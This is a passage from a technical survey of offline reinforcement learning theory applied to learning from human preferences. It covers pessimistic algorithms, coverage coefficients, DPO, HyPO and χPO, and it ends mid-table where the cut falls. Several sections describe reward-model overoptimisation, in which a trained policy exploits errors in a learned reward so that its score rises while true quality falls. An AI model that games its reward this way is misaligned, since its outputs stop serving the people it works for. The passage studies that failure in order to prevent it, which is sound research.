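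The coefficient used earlier, the average of w², rises only to about 2 under the same shift. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) use the same arithmetic in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with responses in place of prompts, to argue for the averaged version. In their example, a policy gives a response with probability ε and the data contain it with probability ε². The largest ratio is 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the average of w² never exceeds 2. They count this as an advantage, and it is one for bounding average reward, because a response that the policy rarely gives contributes little to the average. The largest ratio is the better measure for someone who cares about that one response in particular.

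For S prompts, where S is at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the rule's expected regret, up to logarithmic factors, by a constant times

√[S(C − 1)/N] + S/N,

and they prove a lower bound of the same form for every algorithm. The rule is therefore close to optimal at all levels of coverage once there are two or more prompts. The second term is the cost of prompts where the best response never appears in the data.

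The formula connects imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions and ignores rewards, with offline reinforcement learning. Theorists had studied the two separately. When C is 1, the data come from an expert who always gives the best response. The first term vanishes and the regret falls as 1/N, the same rate as for imitation learning. As C grows, the first term dominates and the regret falls as 1/√N, the usual rate for offline reinforcement learning. The same rule achieves both rates without anyone having to specify which kind of data it has.

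Simple copying, which chooses the most frequent response at each prompt, does not adapt in this way. If C is 1.1, the data policy's most frequent response can be wrong on about a tenth of prompts and match an expert's on the rest. Copying then has a regret of at least 0.1, however much data there is.

| Setting | Coverage | Regret bound for the rule | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
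| One prompt | C between 1 and 2 | √(C/N) | shrinks exponentially in N |
| One prompt | C at least 2 | √(C/N) | √(C/N) |
| S prompts, one response each | any C | √[S(C − 1)/N] + S/N | √[S(C − 1)/N] + S/N |
| S states, many steps | any C | √[SC / ((1 − γ)⁵N)] | √[S(C − 1) / ((1 − γ)³N)] + S / ((1 − γ)²N) |

(The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.)

Language models can face far more prompts than there are records. With a million possible prompts and 100,000 records, S/N is 10, and the bound is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. The lower bound has the same form, so another algorithm cannot fix this unless something connects one prompt to another. Long responses cause a similar problem, because a model rarely writes the same text twice and N(y) is almost always 0 or 1. Counting records works when there are few situations and actions, but text requires a measure of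 uncertainty that carries over between similar prompts and similar responses.

### Many steps

When a decision affects later situations, the learner has to apply the penalty at every step, because an overestimate at a late step would otherwise enter the targets for earlier ones. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h it

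1. estimates the value of every action in every state from the recorded reward plus the value already computed for the next state,
2. subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a),
3. limits the result to the range of rewards still possible, and
4. picks the action with the highest remaining value.

The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate in the first step is off by more than Γ_h(s, a) anywhere. Given that, the regret from any starting state is at most

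2 × the sum, over steps h, of the average of Γ_h(s, a) along the optimal policy's path.

This is the three-line result applied to a path instead of a single response. It assumes nothing about coverage, because poor coverage of the path only makes the bound larger. In Mao's problem with two junctions, for example, the penalty gives the unrecorded actions at the second junction a low value. Turning left at the start therefore also has a low value, so the learner goes right.

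Jin and colleagues also give a penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a list of d features φ(s, a). It is

Γ_h(s, a) = β √[φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)],

where Λ_h adds up the products φφᵀ over all records at step h, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The penalty is small when many records have features pointing in a similar direction, even if none of them contains the state s. If every state-action pair has its own separate feature, the formula reduces to β divided by roughly the square root of the number of records. No algorithm can do better than the resulting bound by more than about the factor β, which grows with d and with the number of steps. So features offer a way round the counting problem, provided that they describe the rewards correctly in places where there are no records.

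Rashidinejad and colleagues' multi-step algorithm uses record counts and needs about SC / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²] records to guarantee a regret of ε. Their lower bound has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵, so at γ = 0.99 the two differ by a factor of 10,000. Chen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 by using a penalty that depends on how much the next state's value varies and by reusing the whole dataset in every round. The required number of records can be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the problem, so a learner can find a good policy from data too sparse to show how the environment works as a whole.

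Subtracting a penalty at every state can be too cautious. Suppose a policy leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the data show that one state is worth 0.9 and the other 0.1, but not which is which. The lower bound for each state is 0.1, so a learner that penalises them separately values the policy at 0.1, even though the policy is worth 0.5 in either case.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by applying pessimism only to a policy's value at the initial state. For each policy, the algorithm keeps every function in the class F that comes close to satisfying the Bellman equation on the data, and takes the lowest initial value that any of these functions assigns to the policy. It then returns the policy with the highest such value. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for offline learning from preferences, is still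 based on this procedure.

Xie and colleagues' regret bound holds against any policy in the class. It splits the policy's path into a part that the data cover well and a remainder. The error on the well-covered part shrinks as √(C/N). The error on the remainder depends on how much the surviving functions disagree there, so if they all agree, the lack of data does not increase the bound. That agreement comes from the choice of F, and it helps only if F contains a good approximation to the true values. The bound also requires F to be approximately complete, as fitted Q-iteration did.

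They measure coverage by how much larger the Bellman error of a function in F can be on the policy's path than on the data. This measure can be much smaller than the largest density ratio, because two distributions can differ greatly even when every function in F has the same Bellman error on both. Zhu and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears as F becomes richer, because the measure approaches the largest density ratio. Large neural networks can represent a vast range of functions, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage remains for them.

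### What the guarantee promises

The results of 2020 and 2021 also apply when the data do not cover the best policy. With high probability, the learned policy is nearly as good, on average, as *any* policy that the data cover well. The data always cover the policy that produced them, with a coefficient of 1, so the learned policy should never be much worse than that policy. Xie and colleagues describe this as a "best effort" guarantee, under which the learned policy is near-optimal when coverage is good and, in the worst case, no better than the policy that produced the data.

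The guarantees differ between algorithms. If the data policy spreads its answers evenly over m responses to one prompt, the three-line proof bounds the count-based rule's shortfall against that policy at roughly √(m/N), which is uninformative when m exceeds N. Several later pessimistic algorithms have guarantees only against the optimal policy, and so have none if the data fail to cover it. Zhu and colleagues list three of these among the eight algorithms they compare. Their own algorithm, A-Crab, competes with any covered policy and runs efficiently, but the developer must supply a class of functions that contains the density ratio of the policy to be matched.

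A pessimistic learner can do far better than the data policy where the data policy was inconsistent. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 records, of which 950 show a harmful response with an average reward of 0.2 and 50 show a helpful response with an average reward of 0.9. The data policy's average reward on this prompt was about 0.24. The lower bounds, again at 99% confidence, are 0.14 for the harmful response and 0.66 for the helpful one, so the rule always gives the helpful response. It would do the same with only six records of the helpful response, if their average reward was also 0.9.

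Now suppose all 1,000 records contain the harmful response. Its lower bound is about 0.15. Rashidinejad and colleagues set the estimate to 0 and the penalty to 1 for a response with no records, so its lower bound is −1. The rule therefore selects the harmful response every time, even though the records clearly show that it is bad. This is consistent with the theorem, because no covered policy does better on this prompt. The penalty measures how little the learner knows about a response, not how much damage the response could do. An unrecorded refusal or suggestion to call a doctor gets the same −1 as any other unrecorded response.

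## From rewards to human comparisons, 2023

The pessimistic algorithms of 2020 and 2021 learn from recorded rewards, but preference data contain only labels on pairs of responses. In 2023 two groups adapted pessimism to such data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Banghua Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) deals with rewards that are linear in known features, and *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) deals with more general ones. (A different Zhu led the work on A-Crab.) Both approaches need data that cover pairs of responses.

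### Coverage of pairs

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. Annotators have compared A with B 10,000 times and C with D 10,000 times. Each response appears equally often, so no policy can have a density ratio above 4. But if we add 1 to the rewards of both C and D, the probability of every label stays the same. We therefore cannot determine from the data whether A is better than C.

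The data determine the difference in reward between any two responses connected by a chain of comparisons, even if annotators never compared the two directly. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the link with the fewest comparisons. For two responses of about equal reward, n comparisons give an estimated difference with a variance of about 4/n, and variances add along a chain. If annotators compare A with B 10,000 times but B with C only 100 times, the standard error is about 0.02 for the difference between A and B and about 0.2 for the difference between A and C, nearly all of it from the second link.

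Since long responses rarely repeat, the picture for real preference data would consist almost entirely of isolated pairs. Zhu and colleagues use features to connect these pairs. They assume that every combination of prompt x and response y has a known vector of d features, φ(x, y), and that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, θ*·φ(x, y). For a language model, the features are usually the output of the model with its last layer removed.

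A comparison then gives information about θ* only along the difference φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀), so anything the two responses have in common cancels. If both responses in every medical comparison recommended seeing a doctor, even a million comparisons would not show how much that recommendation affects the reward.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
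2. Compute the covariance of feature differences, Σ = (1/n) × the sum of zᵢzᵢᵀ, where zᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i.
3. Form a confidence ellipsoid, which contains every θ with √[(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)] ≤ f. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and long in directions where they seldom did.
4. For each policy π, find the lowest value of θ·(φ̄(π) − v) over the ellipsoid. Here φ̄(π) is the average feature vector when prompts come from ρ and responses from π, and v is a fixed reference vector.
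5. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible. The radius is

f = constant × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²],

where B limits the length of θ and γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible reward differences. (The slope shrinks quickly as the range of rewards grows.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true θ*.

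The minimum in step 4 has a formula:

θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f × √[(φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄(π) − v)].

This is an estimate minus a penalty, as in the lower-confidence-bound rule, with the covariance matrix in place of the record count.

The reference vector v is new, and Zhu and colleagues explain it with an example that has one prompt and two responses. Let y₀ have features (1, 1) and y₁ have features (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the comparisons give no information about the weight on the first feature, which both responses share. With v = 0, the algorithm treats that weight as a source of uncertainty. At λ = 0.0001, the square root in the penalty is about 100.005 for y₀ and 100 for y₁. These values make the regret bound very large, and because the two penalties are almost equal, the algorithm chooses as a greedy learner would.

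Now let v be the features of y₁. The square root is 0 for y₁ and about 1 for y₀, so the algorithm picks y₀ only if its estimated advantage is greater than f. This caution is sensible because the choice depends only on how much better one response is than the other. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

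regret ≤ constant × f × Λ, where Λ = √[(φ̄(π†) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄(π†) − v)].

The proof follows the same steps as the three-line argument for the lower-confidence-bound rule. Only the comparator π† appears in Λ, and it can be any policy. If annotators rank several responses at a time, the developer can split each ranking into pairs and get the same kind of guarantee.

### A best response that nobody compared

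The quantity Λ measures feature coverage, meaning how well the recorded differences cover the direction from the reference vector to the comparator's average features. A density ratio asks how often the data contain the comparator's own responses. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the two measures disagree completely. It has one prompt and four responses, which we can imagine as answers that are right or wrong and polite or curt. (A third feature is 0 for every response and plays no part.)

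| Response | Wrong | Polite | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and polite | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong and curt | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right and curt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and polite | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the two wrong answers, and the other is between the wrong, curt answer and the right, curt answer. The best response appears in none of them, so its density ratio is infinite.

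Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer wins the single comparison with the right one about 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the weight on wrongness positive, and a greedy learner then picks a wrong answer, with a regret of at least 1. More data of the same kind does not help, because still only one comparison bears on wrongness. The expected regret stays near 0.27 for large n, and the theorem's lower bound is 0.1 for every n above 1.

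The pessimistic algorithm does well on the same data. Its penalty for the wrong answers does not shrink as n grows. The best response differs from the right, curt one only in politeness, and n − 1 comparisons measure the value of politeness. If v is set to the features of the right, curt answer, which are 0, then Λ is close to 1 and the regret falls as 1/√n.

This success depends on politeness adding the same value to right answers as to wrong ones. If politeness made right answers worse, perhaps by delaying urgent instructions, no comparison in the dataset would show this. The confidence ellipsoid would be just as narrow, and the algorithm would still choose the polite answer.

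Feature coverage is never much worse than coverage by density ratios. If v is the average feature vector of the data policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that Λ is at most the square root of the largest density ratio. Feature coverage can also be far better, as in the example, which is why it matters for prompts missing from the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) still relies on a feature-level condition.

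No algorithm can improve much on the guarantee in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that when d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and there are enough comparisons, every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with that coverage. Ignoring constants, a model with 3,072 features and Λ = 2 would need about 1.2 million comparisons to reduce the regret to 0.1. The proof uses problems in which each of d/3 prompts has its own features, so a comparison on one prompt gives no information about the others.

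### What the guarantee assumes

The features must be known and fixed, but in practice developers often keep adjusting them while training the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained with human feedback. Zhu and colleagues also analyse rewards that are nonlinear in the adjustable weights. For these rewards, their error bound includes a term for the curvature of the reward function that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

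The reward must also be linear in those features, both on the recorded prompts and on the prompts where the policy will act. A linear model can fit every recorded comparison and still be wrong elsewhere. The ellipsoid measures only the uncertainty about θ*, assuming the reward is linear.

Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. That model allows for random disagreement among annotators. But if annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, maximum likelihood estimation fits a reward that favours confidence, and more data shrinks the ellipsoid around the wrong weights.

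Finally, Zhu and colleagues draw the comparison prompts from the same distribution ρ on which they evaluate the policy. Their proof doesn't require this, because it treats the recorded pairs as fixed. The developer could therefore use a different deployment distribution in step 4 and compute Λ for it, but would have to know that distribution, and the linear model would have to hold there.

### General reward classes

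Neural networks do not have fixed features, so Zhan and colleagues replaced the linear model with any class of reward functions that contains the true one. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function whose likelihood on the labels is close to the maximum. For each policy, it finds the smallest advantage over a baseline policy μ_ref under any of the functions it kept, then returns the policy for which this value is largest. The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference vector.

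Their coverage coefficient C_r is the largest value, over all reward functions r in the class, of

The ratio is the average error of r on the difference between a response from π† and one from μ_ref, divided by the root mean squared error of r on the recorded differences.

C_r is 0 if all these values are negative. The number of comparisons needed for a regret of ε is proportional to C_r² × (log of the size of the class) / ε², times a factor that depends on the reward range. For linear rewards, this matches the earlier guarantee up to logarithmic factors. When the class contains every possible function and μ_ref is the data policy, C_r rises to the square root of the largest density ratio. Feature coverage helps only to the extent that the class rules out reward functions that fit the recorded pairs but differ elsewhere.

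Subtracting a baseline gives a guarantee that the count-based rule lacked. If π† is the baseline itself, C_r is 0, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline on average, with no error term. This holds because the algorithm could always return the baseline, whose advantage over itself is 0 under every reward function. The policy it returns therefore has a worst-case advantage of at least 0 across the reward functions kept, and its true advantage cannot be lower if the true reward is among them.

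Some classes of reward functions are too rich to learn from any amount of data. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies responses that are either good or bad. The learner receives labels for several responses to each training prompt, and must then pick a good response from a new batch generated by the same reference policy. The "alignment dimension" is the size of the largest set of prompts, each with two candidate responses, for which the class allows every possible pattern of which candidate is the good one. Learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. Because the reference policy generates all the candidates, training cannot push the model towards unfamiliar responses. If that policy gives a good response 10% of the time, about 46 candidates are enough to include one with 99% probability. However, new prompts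 must come from the training distribution.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Zhan and colleagues also study decisions with many steps, where annotators compare whole trajectories. Coverage of each step is a much weaker condition than coverage of the whole trajectory. If the comparator's ratio to the data is 1.5 at each of 50 steps, the ratio for whole trajectories can be 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. They prove that coverage of each step is not enough, even when the total reward is a sum over steps. For any per-step coverage coefficient above 1, there are such problems on which every algorithm's regret stays above a constant, however many comparisons it has.

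A small example shows how this can happen. At each of two steps, the choice is left or right. The data contain only the trajectories left-left and right-right, in equal numbers, so each choice appears half the time at each step. In one version of the problem, left gives a reward of 1 at the first step and right gives a reward of 1 at the second. In the other version, the rewards are swapped. Both recorded trajectories have a total reward of 1 in both versions, so the labels are identical. But left-right has a total reward of 2 in the first version and 0 in the second.

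Ren and Xie reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026, with a guarantee based on per-step coverage. They assume that a single policy produced the data and chose each action from the current state alone. If both first moves lead to the same state, the policy's second move cannot depend on its first, so left-right and right-left would also appear in the data. The guarantee also requires assumptions about the class of value functions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives a similar result for outcome labels. Under standard coverage assumptions, learning from them needs more data than learning from labels for each step by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

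The distinction between per-step and whole-response coverage makes no difference for text generation, because the state and action at the last token together make up the whole response. The largest per-step ratio is therefore at least the ratio for the complete response, and Ren and Xie's guarantee requires the same coverage as before. Per-step coverage could be easier to get for a robot, whose current position may be all that matters for its next move.

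### Running pessimism on a language model

FREEHAND is more a statistical result than a practical method. For each policy it considers, it has to find the reward function that gives that policy the lowest value, among the reward functions that fit the labels almost as well as the best one. With neural networks, that means solving a separate training problem for each policy, inside a search over policies. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the strict limit on fit with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues likewise say their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the original model as a rough substitute, and offer their analysis as a reason for using it.

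Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the penalty approach into an algorithm with a guarantee. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds a reward function that is unfavourable to the current policy, with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood differences on the recorded pairs, and then improves the policy against that function. The theory sets the weight of the penalty in proportion to the comparator's coverage coefficient, which a developer would not normally know. Wang and Zhou tested the algorithm using human feedback on eight simulated robotics tasks, so the results do not show how well it works on text.

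In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) developed a version that does run on language models. They turned a worst-case reward objective into a single loss function that a developer can minimise directly, and proved that the resulting policy competes with the best policy the data cover. Models trained with this loss and a second technique that weakens the influence of doubtful labels scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. These benchmarks measure average quality and don't test the guarantee on poorly covered prompts.

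Changing the objective can also remove the need for confidence sets. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) includes the KL penalty in the objective and shows that plain maximum likelihood is then enough, given coverage of a single policy. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This works because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for the penalised objective never gives a response more than e^(1/β) times its reference probability, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is necessary as well as sufficient for this kind of objective. A policy that is close to optimal on the penalised objective can still earn much less true reward than the best unpenalised policy.

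### When scores are available

When a developer has a numerical score for each response, from a person or an automatic checker, they can train with a pointwise loss, which fits each score, or a pairwise loss, which fits the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that the true reward is a learnable function of the prompt and response plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt. For instance, every answer to a hard question might get a low score. That amount cancels from every difference, but it remains in the scores that the pointwise loss fits, which can distort the ranking of responses.

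Taking differences also discards information. If 1% of responses have some property, only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs differ in it, and the other pairs provide no information about its value. A pointwise loss can also learn from comparisons across prompts. For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues find that either loss can have the better error bound, depending on the features and on how much scores vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to the response. In simulations without such variation, the pointwise loss had lower regret in every instance where the data contained at least some of the rarer actions.

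Their language-model experiment closely matches the setting of fixed features and linear rewards. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model, and represented each response by 3,072 numbers from the model's final layer. Three existing reward models supplied the scores. They fitted linear scoring functions on 800 prompts and used them to select responses on the other 200. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, the pairwise loss gave significantly lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

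Collecting more responses to the same prompts reduces the noise within each prompt, but Lee and colleagues point out that it provides no information about unseen prompts unless the class of reward functions has further structure. For finite classes, both losses have an error term that shrinks only as the number of distinct prompts grows.

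## Training directly on comparisons, and why staying close to the original model is not enough

Language model developers have mostly relied on the KL penalty to keep training away from poorly covered responses, but it is a weak substitute for pessimism. The most popular offline method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't measure the divergence on responses outside the dataset.

### From the penalised objective to a loss on comparisons

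Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the usual objective. For one prompt x and a reward function r, training should maximise

(average of r(x, y) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

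where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. Taking logarithms then expresses the reward in terms of that policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Every policy therefore has an *implicit reward*, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and a developer can fit the policy to the labels as if it were a reward model. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one, DPO minimises the sum over comparisons of

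−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in reward into a probability of winning.

The algebra is exact, and several papers have described DPO as equivalent to RLHF. Song and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only if the implicit reward is right for every prompt and response, whereas maximum likelihood makes it accurate only on average over the data. DPO also doesn't compute the KL divergence, which is an average over responses from π. The DPO loss uses only recorded responses, so training doesn't measure how much probability has moved to responses outside the data.

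### Probability that moves to unrecorded responses

Song and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, so no comparison contains C. Let A and B both have a true reward of 0, and let β be 0.1. Suppose a policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both A and B. This small error cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the policy still predicts the labels perfectly. But it gives A and B a probability of only about 0.452 each, and the remaining probability, about 0.095, goes to C.

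The reference policy never produces C, so the KL divergence is infinite and Song and colleagues' value, which includes the KL penalty, is −∞, however small the error on the data. If we count only true reward, the policy loses at most 9.5% of the reward range. However, the example favours DPO by assuming that the implicit reward is nearly right in level as well as in differences. DPO's training loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B), so a policy that gives C a probability of 99% and splits the rest evenly has exactly the same training loss. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss.

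This can happen even if the reference policy doesn't exclude any response. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference policy produces the worst of three responses 10% of the time. The dataset has a single comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the middle response has probability 0, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between the other two. One solution therefore gives the worst response a probability of one half.

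Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage, the one-step form of all-policy concentrability, is sufficient to bound DPO's regret. The regret is then at most a constant times C_glo × √ε, where C_glo is the coverage coefficient and ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data. For responses of 100 tokens, C_glo is at least 10^470.

Moving probability to unrecorded responses can also be correct. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of the preferred and rejected responses together, and Song and colleagues describe a case where both should fall. Three responses start with equal probability, and the second has features exactly halfway between those of the other two. Suppose annotators compare only the first two and prefer the second. A linear model then scores the third higher still. If training raises the second response's score by 1 relative to the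 first, the third ends up with a probability of about 67%, while the preferred response falls from 33% to 24%. This is an improvement if the linear model is right. Huang and colleagues construct a case with the same drop, but there the probability moves to a bad response. A developer who sees only the falling probabilities can't tell which case applies.

### Sampling from the current policy

Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model draws new responses from the current policy throughout training. These samples need no new labels, and they let the developer estimate the KL divergence on the responses the policy is likely to produce. In the three-response example, any policy that produces C has an infinite penalty, so it is ruled out unless the reward model gives C an infinite score.

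Song and colleagues can therefore weaken the coverage condition for such training. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The trained policy must do at least as well as π_ref on the penalised objective. Since π_ref has no penalty and an average score of at least −R′, while the trained policy's average score is at most R′, the trained policy's divergence is at most 2R′/β. The data then only need to cover policies within that distance. This condition, called local KL-ball coverage, requires that no policy with an average divergence of at most 2R′/β gives a response more than C_KL times its reference probability. The regret is then at most a constant times C_KL × √ε, where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error on the data.

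They also combine the two approaches in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty, estimated on fresh samples from the current policy, to the DPO loss. HyPO needs no separate reward model. They tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of short summaries, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
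| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved both measures at both sizes, although its win rates were below those others reported for full reinforcement learning. In a test on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09. Both methods raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO by slightly more.

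These results fit the theory's prediction that controlling the divergence helps, but the divergences are far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. The coverage coefficient is the average of π/π_ref over responses from π, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm. An average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm, so

C ≥ exp(KL).

A divergence of 27.1 therefore implies a coefficient C of at least 590 billion. This policy is the closest to its reference in the table, yet its √C is still more than 700,000, so the reward model's typical error would have to be around one part in ten million for the bound to be useful.

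### Finite but enormous constants

A language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so in practice a response like C in the three-response example never has a reference probability of exactly 0. If it were 10^−10 instead, the value of −∞ would become a loss of about 0.19, plus or minus whatever C contributes in true reward. The coverage conditions would also hold, since every ratio would be finite. However, the bound from the global-coverage theorem would be of order 10^10 × 0.01, or 100 million, which is too large to be informative.

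The weaker condition has the same problem. Song and colleagues note that a limit on the KL divergence always implies some limit on the ratio π/π_ref, but the ratio can be as large as exp(KL/π(y|x)). For a response that the policy gives 1% of the time, the ratio can be enormous even when the divergence is modest.

Consider moving 1% of the probability onto a response with a reference probability of 10^−10, while scaling the others down in proportion. The KL divergence is

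0.01 × ln(0.01/10^−10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.17 nats,

where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. At β = 0.1 the move costs only 0.017 units of reward. But the coverage coefficient rises from 1 to about 0.01²/10^−10, or a million, so the bound on the reward model's average error becomes 1,000 times weaker. The logarithm treats a ratio of 100 million as only about 18, and the 1% weight reduces that further.

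A developer sees more of this weakness when β is small. If the reward model wrongly gives this one response a score of 1 and every other response 0, the formula for π_r gives it a probability of about two in a million at β = 0.1, 4.6% at β = 0.05 and 88% at β = 0.04. A reward model is also likely to overrate whole classes of responses, such as those with a certain style or length. If the overrated responses together have a reference probability of one in 10,000, the trained policy produces one of them 69% of the time even at β = 0.1.

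Researchers saw the practical effect before they had this explanation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could track the "true" reward while training on an imperfect copy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, draw the pattern as two curves. As the policy moves away from the reference, the learned reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the learner chooses new responses that annotators did not judge in the dataset.

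Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the KL penalty can fail even more badly when errors in the reward model have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose a response from π_ref scores above t with probability 1/t². Scores above a million then have a probability of 10^−12. Moving 0.1% of the policy's probability onto those responses adds at least 1,000 to the average score and only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. With higher thresholds, the gain in average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because almost every response is the same as before. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), moving the same 0.1% would add about 1,000 nats. Clipping the scores removes the heavy tail, but it does not help with the overrated classes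 of responses described above, whose scores never exceed 1.

### A penalty that measures coverage

Huang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient C(π) apart from a constant shift and scale.

To see why this penalty works, suppose training returns the policy π̂ that maximises Ĵ(π) − βC(π), where Ĵ is the value according to the reward model. Its regret against a comparator π† is then at most

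[J(π†) − Ĵ(π†)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + βC(π†) − βC(π̂).

If s is the reward model's root mean squared error on the data, each bracket is at most s√C for the policy in it. The terms that involve the trained policy are therefore at most s√C(π̂) − βC(π̂). This expression never exceeds s²/(4β), however large C(π̂) is, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. What remains is

regret ≤ s√C(π†) + βC(π†) + s²/(4β).

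Only the comparator's coverage appears. The term βC(π†) is the price of caution, and s²/(4β) is what is left of overoptimisation. With the best choice of β, the whole bound is 2s√C(π†). A KL penalty cannot do this job, since C(π̂) can be a million when the divergence is 0.17. (The full proof has larger constants because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.)

The same trick that gives DPO turns this objective into a loss on comparisons, with one complication. The best policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly 0, and their rewards are then impossible to recover from the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back. If z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward becomes

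β(z + log z)

in place of DPO's β log z. They call the resulting algorithm χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. Apart from this change to the formula, it only clips large differences in implicit reward.

The extra z matters most for responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. To raise such a response's implicit reward by 1 at β = 0.1, DPO has to multiply its probability by about 22,000, while χPO has to multiply it by less than 11. When true rewards run from 0 to 1, the ideal policy can multiply any response's reference probability by at most e^(1/β) under the KL penalty and 1 + 1/β under the mixed one.

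| β | Limit with the KL penalty | Limit with the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
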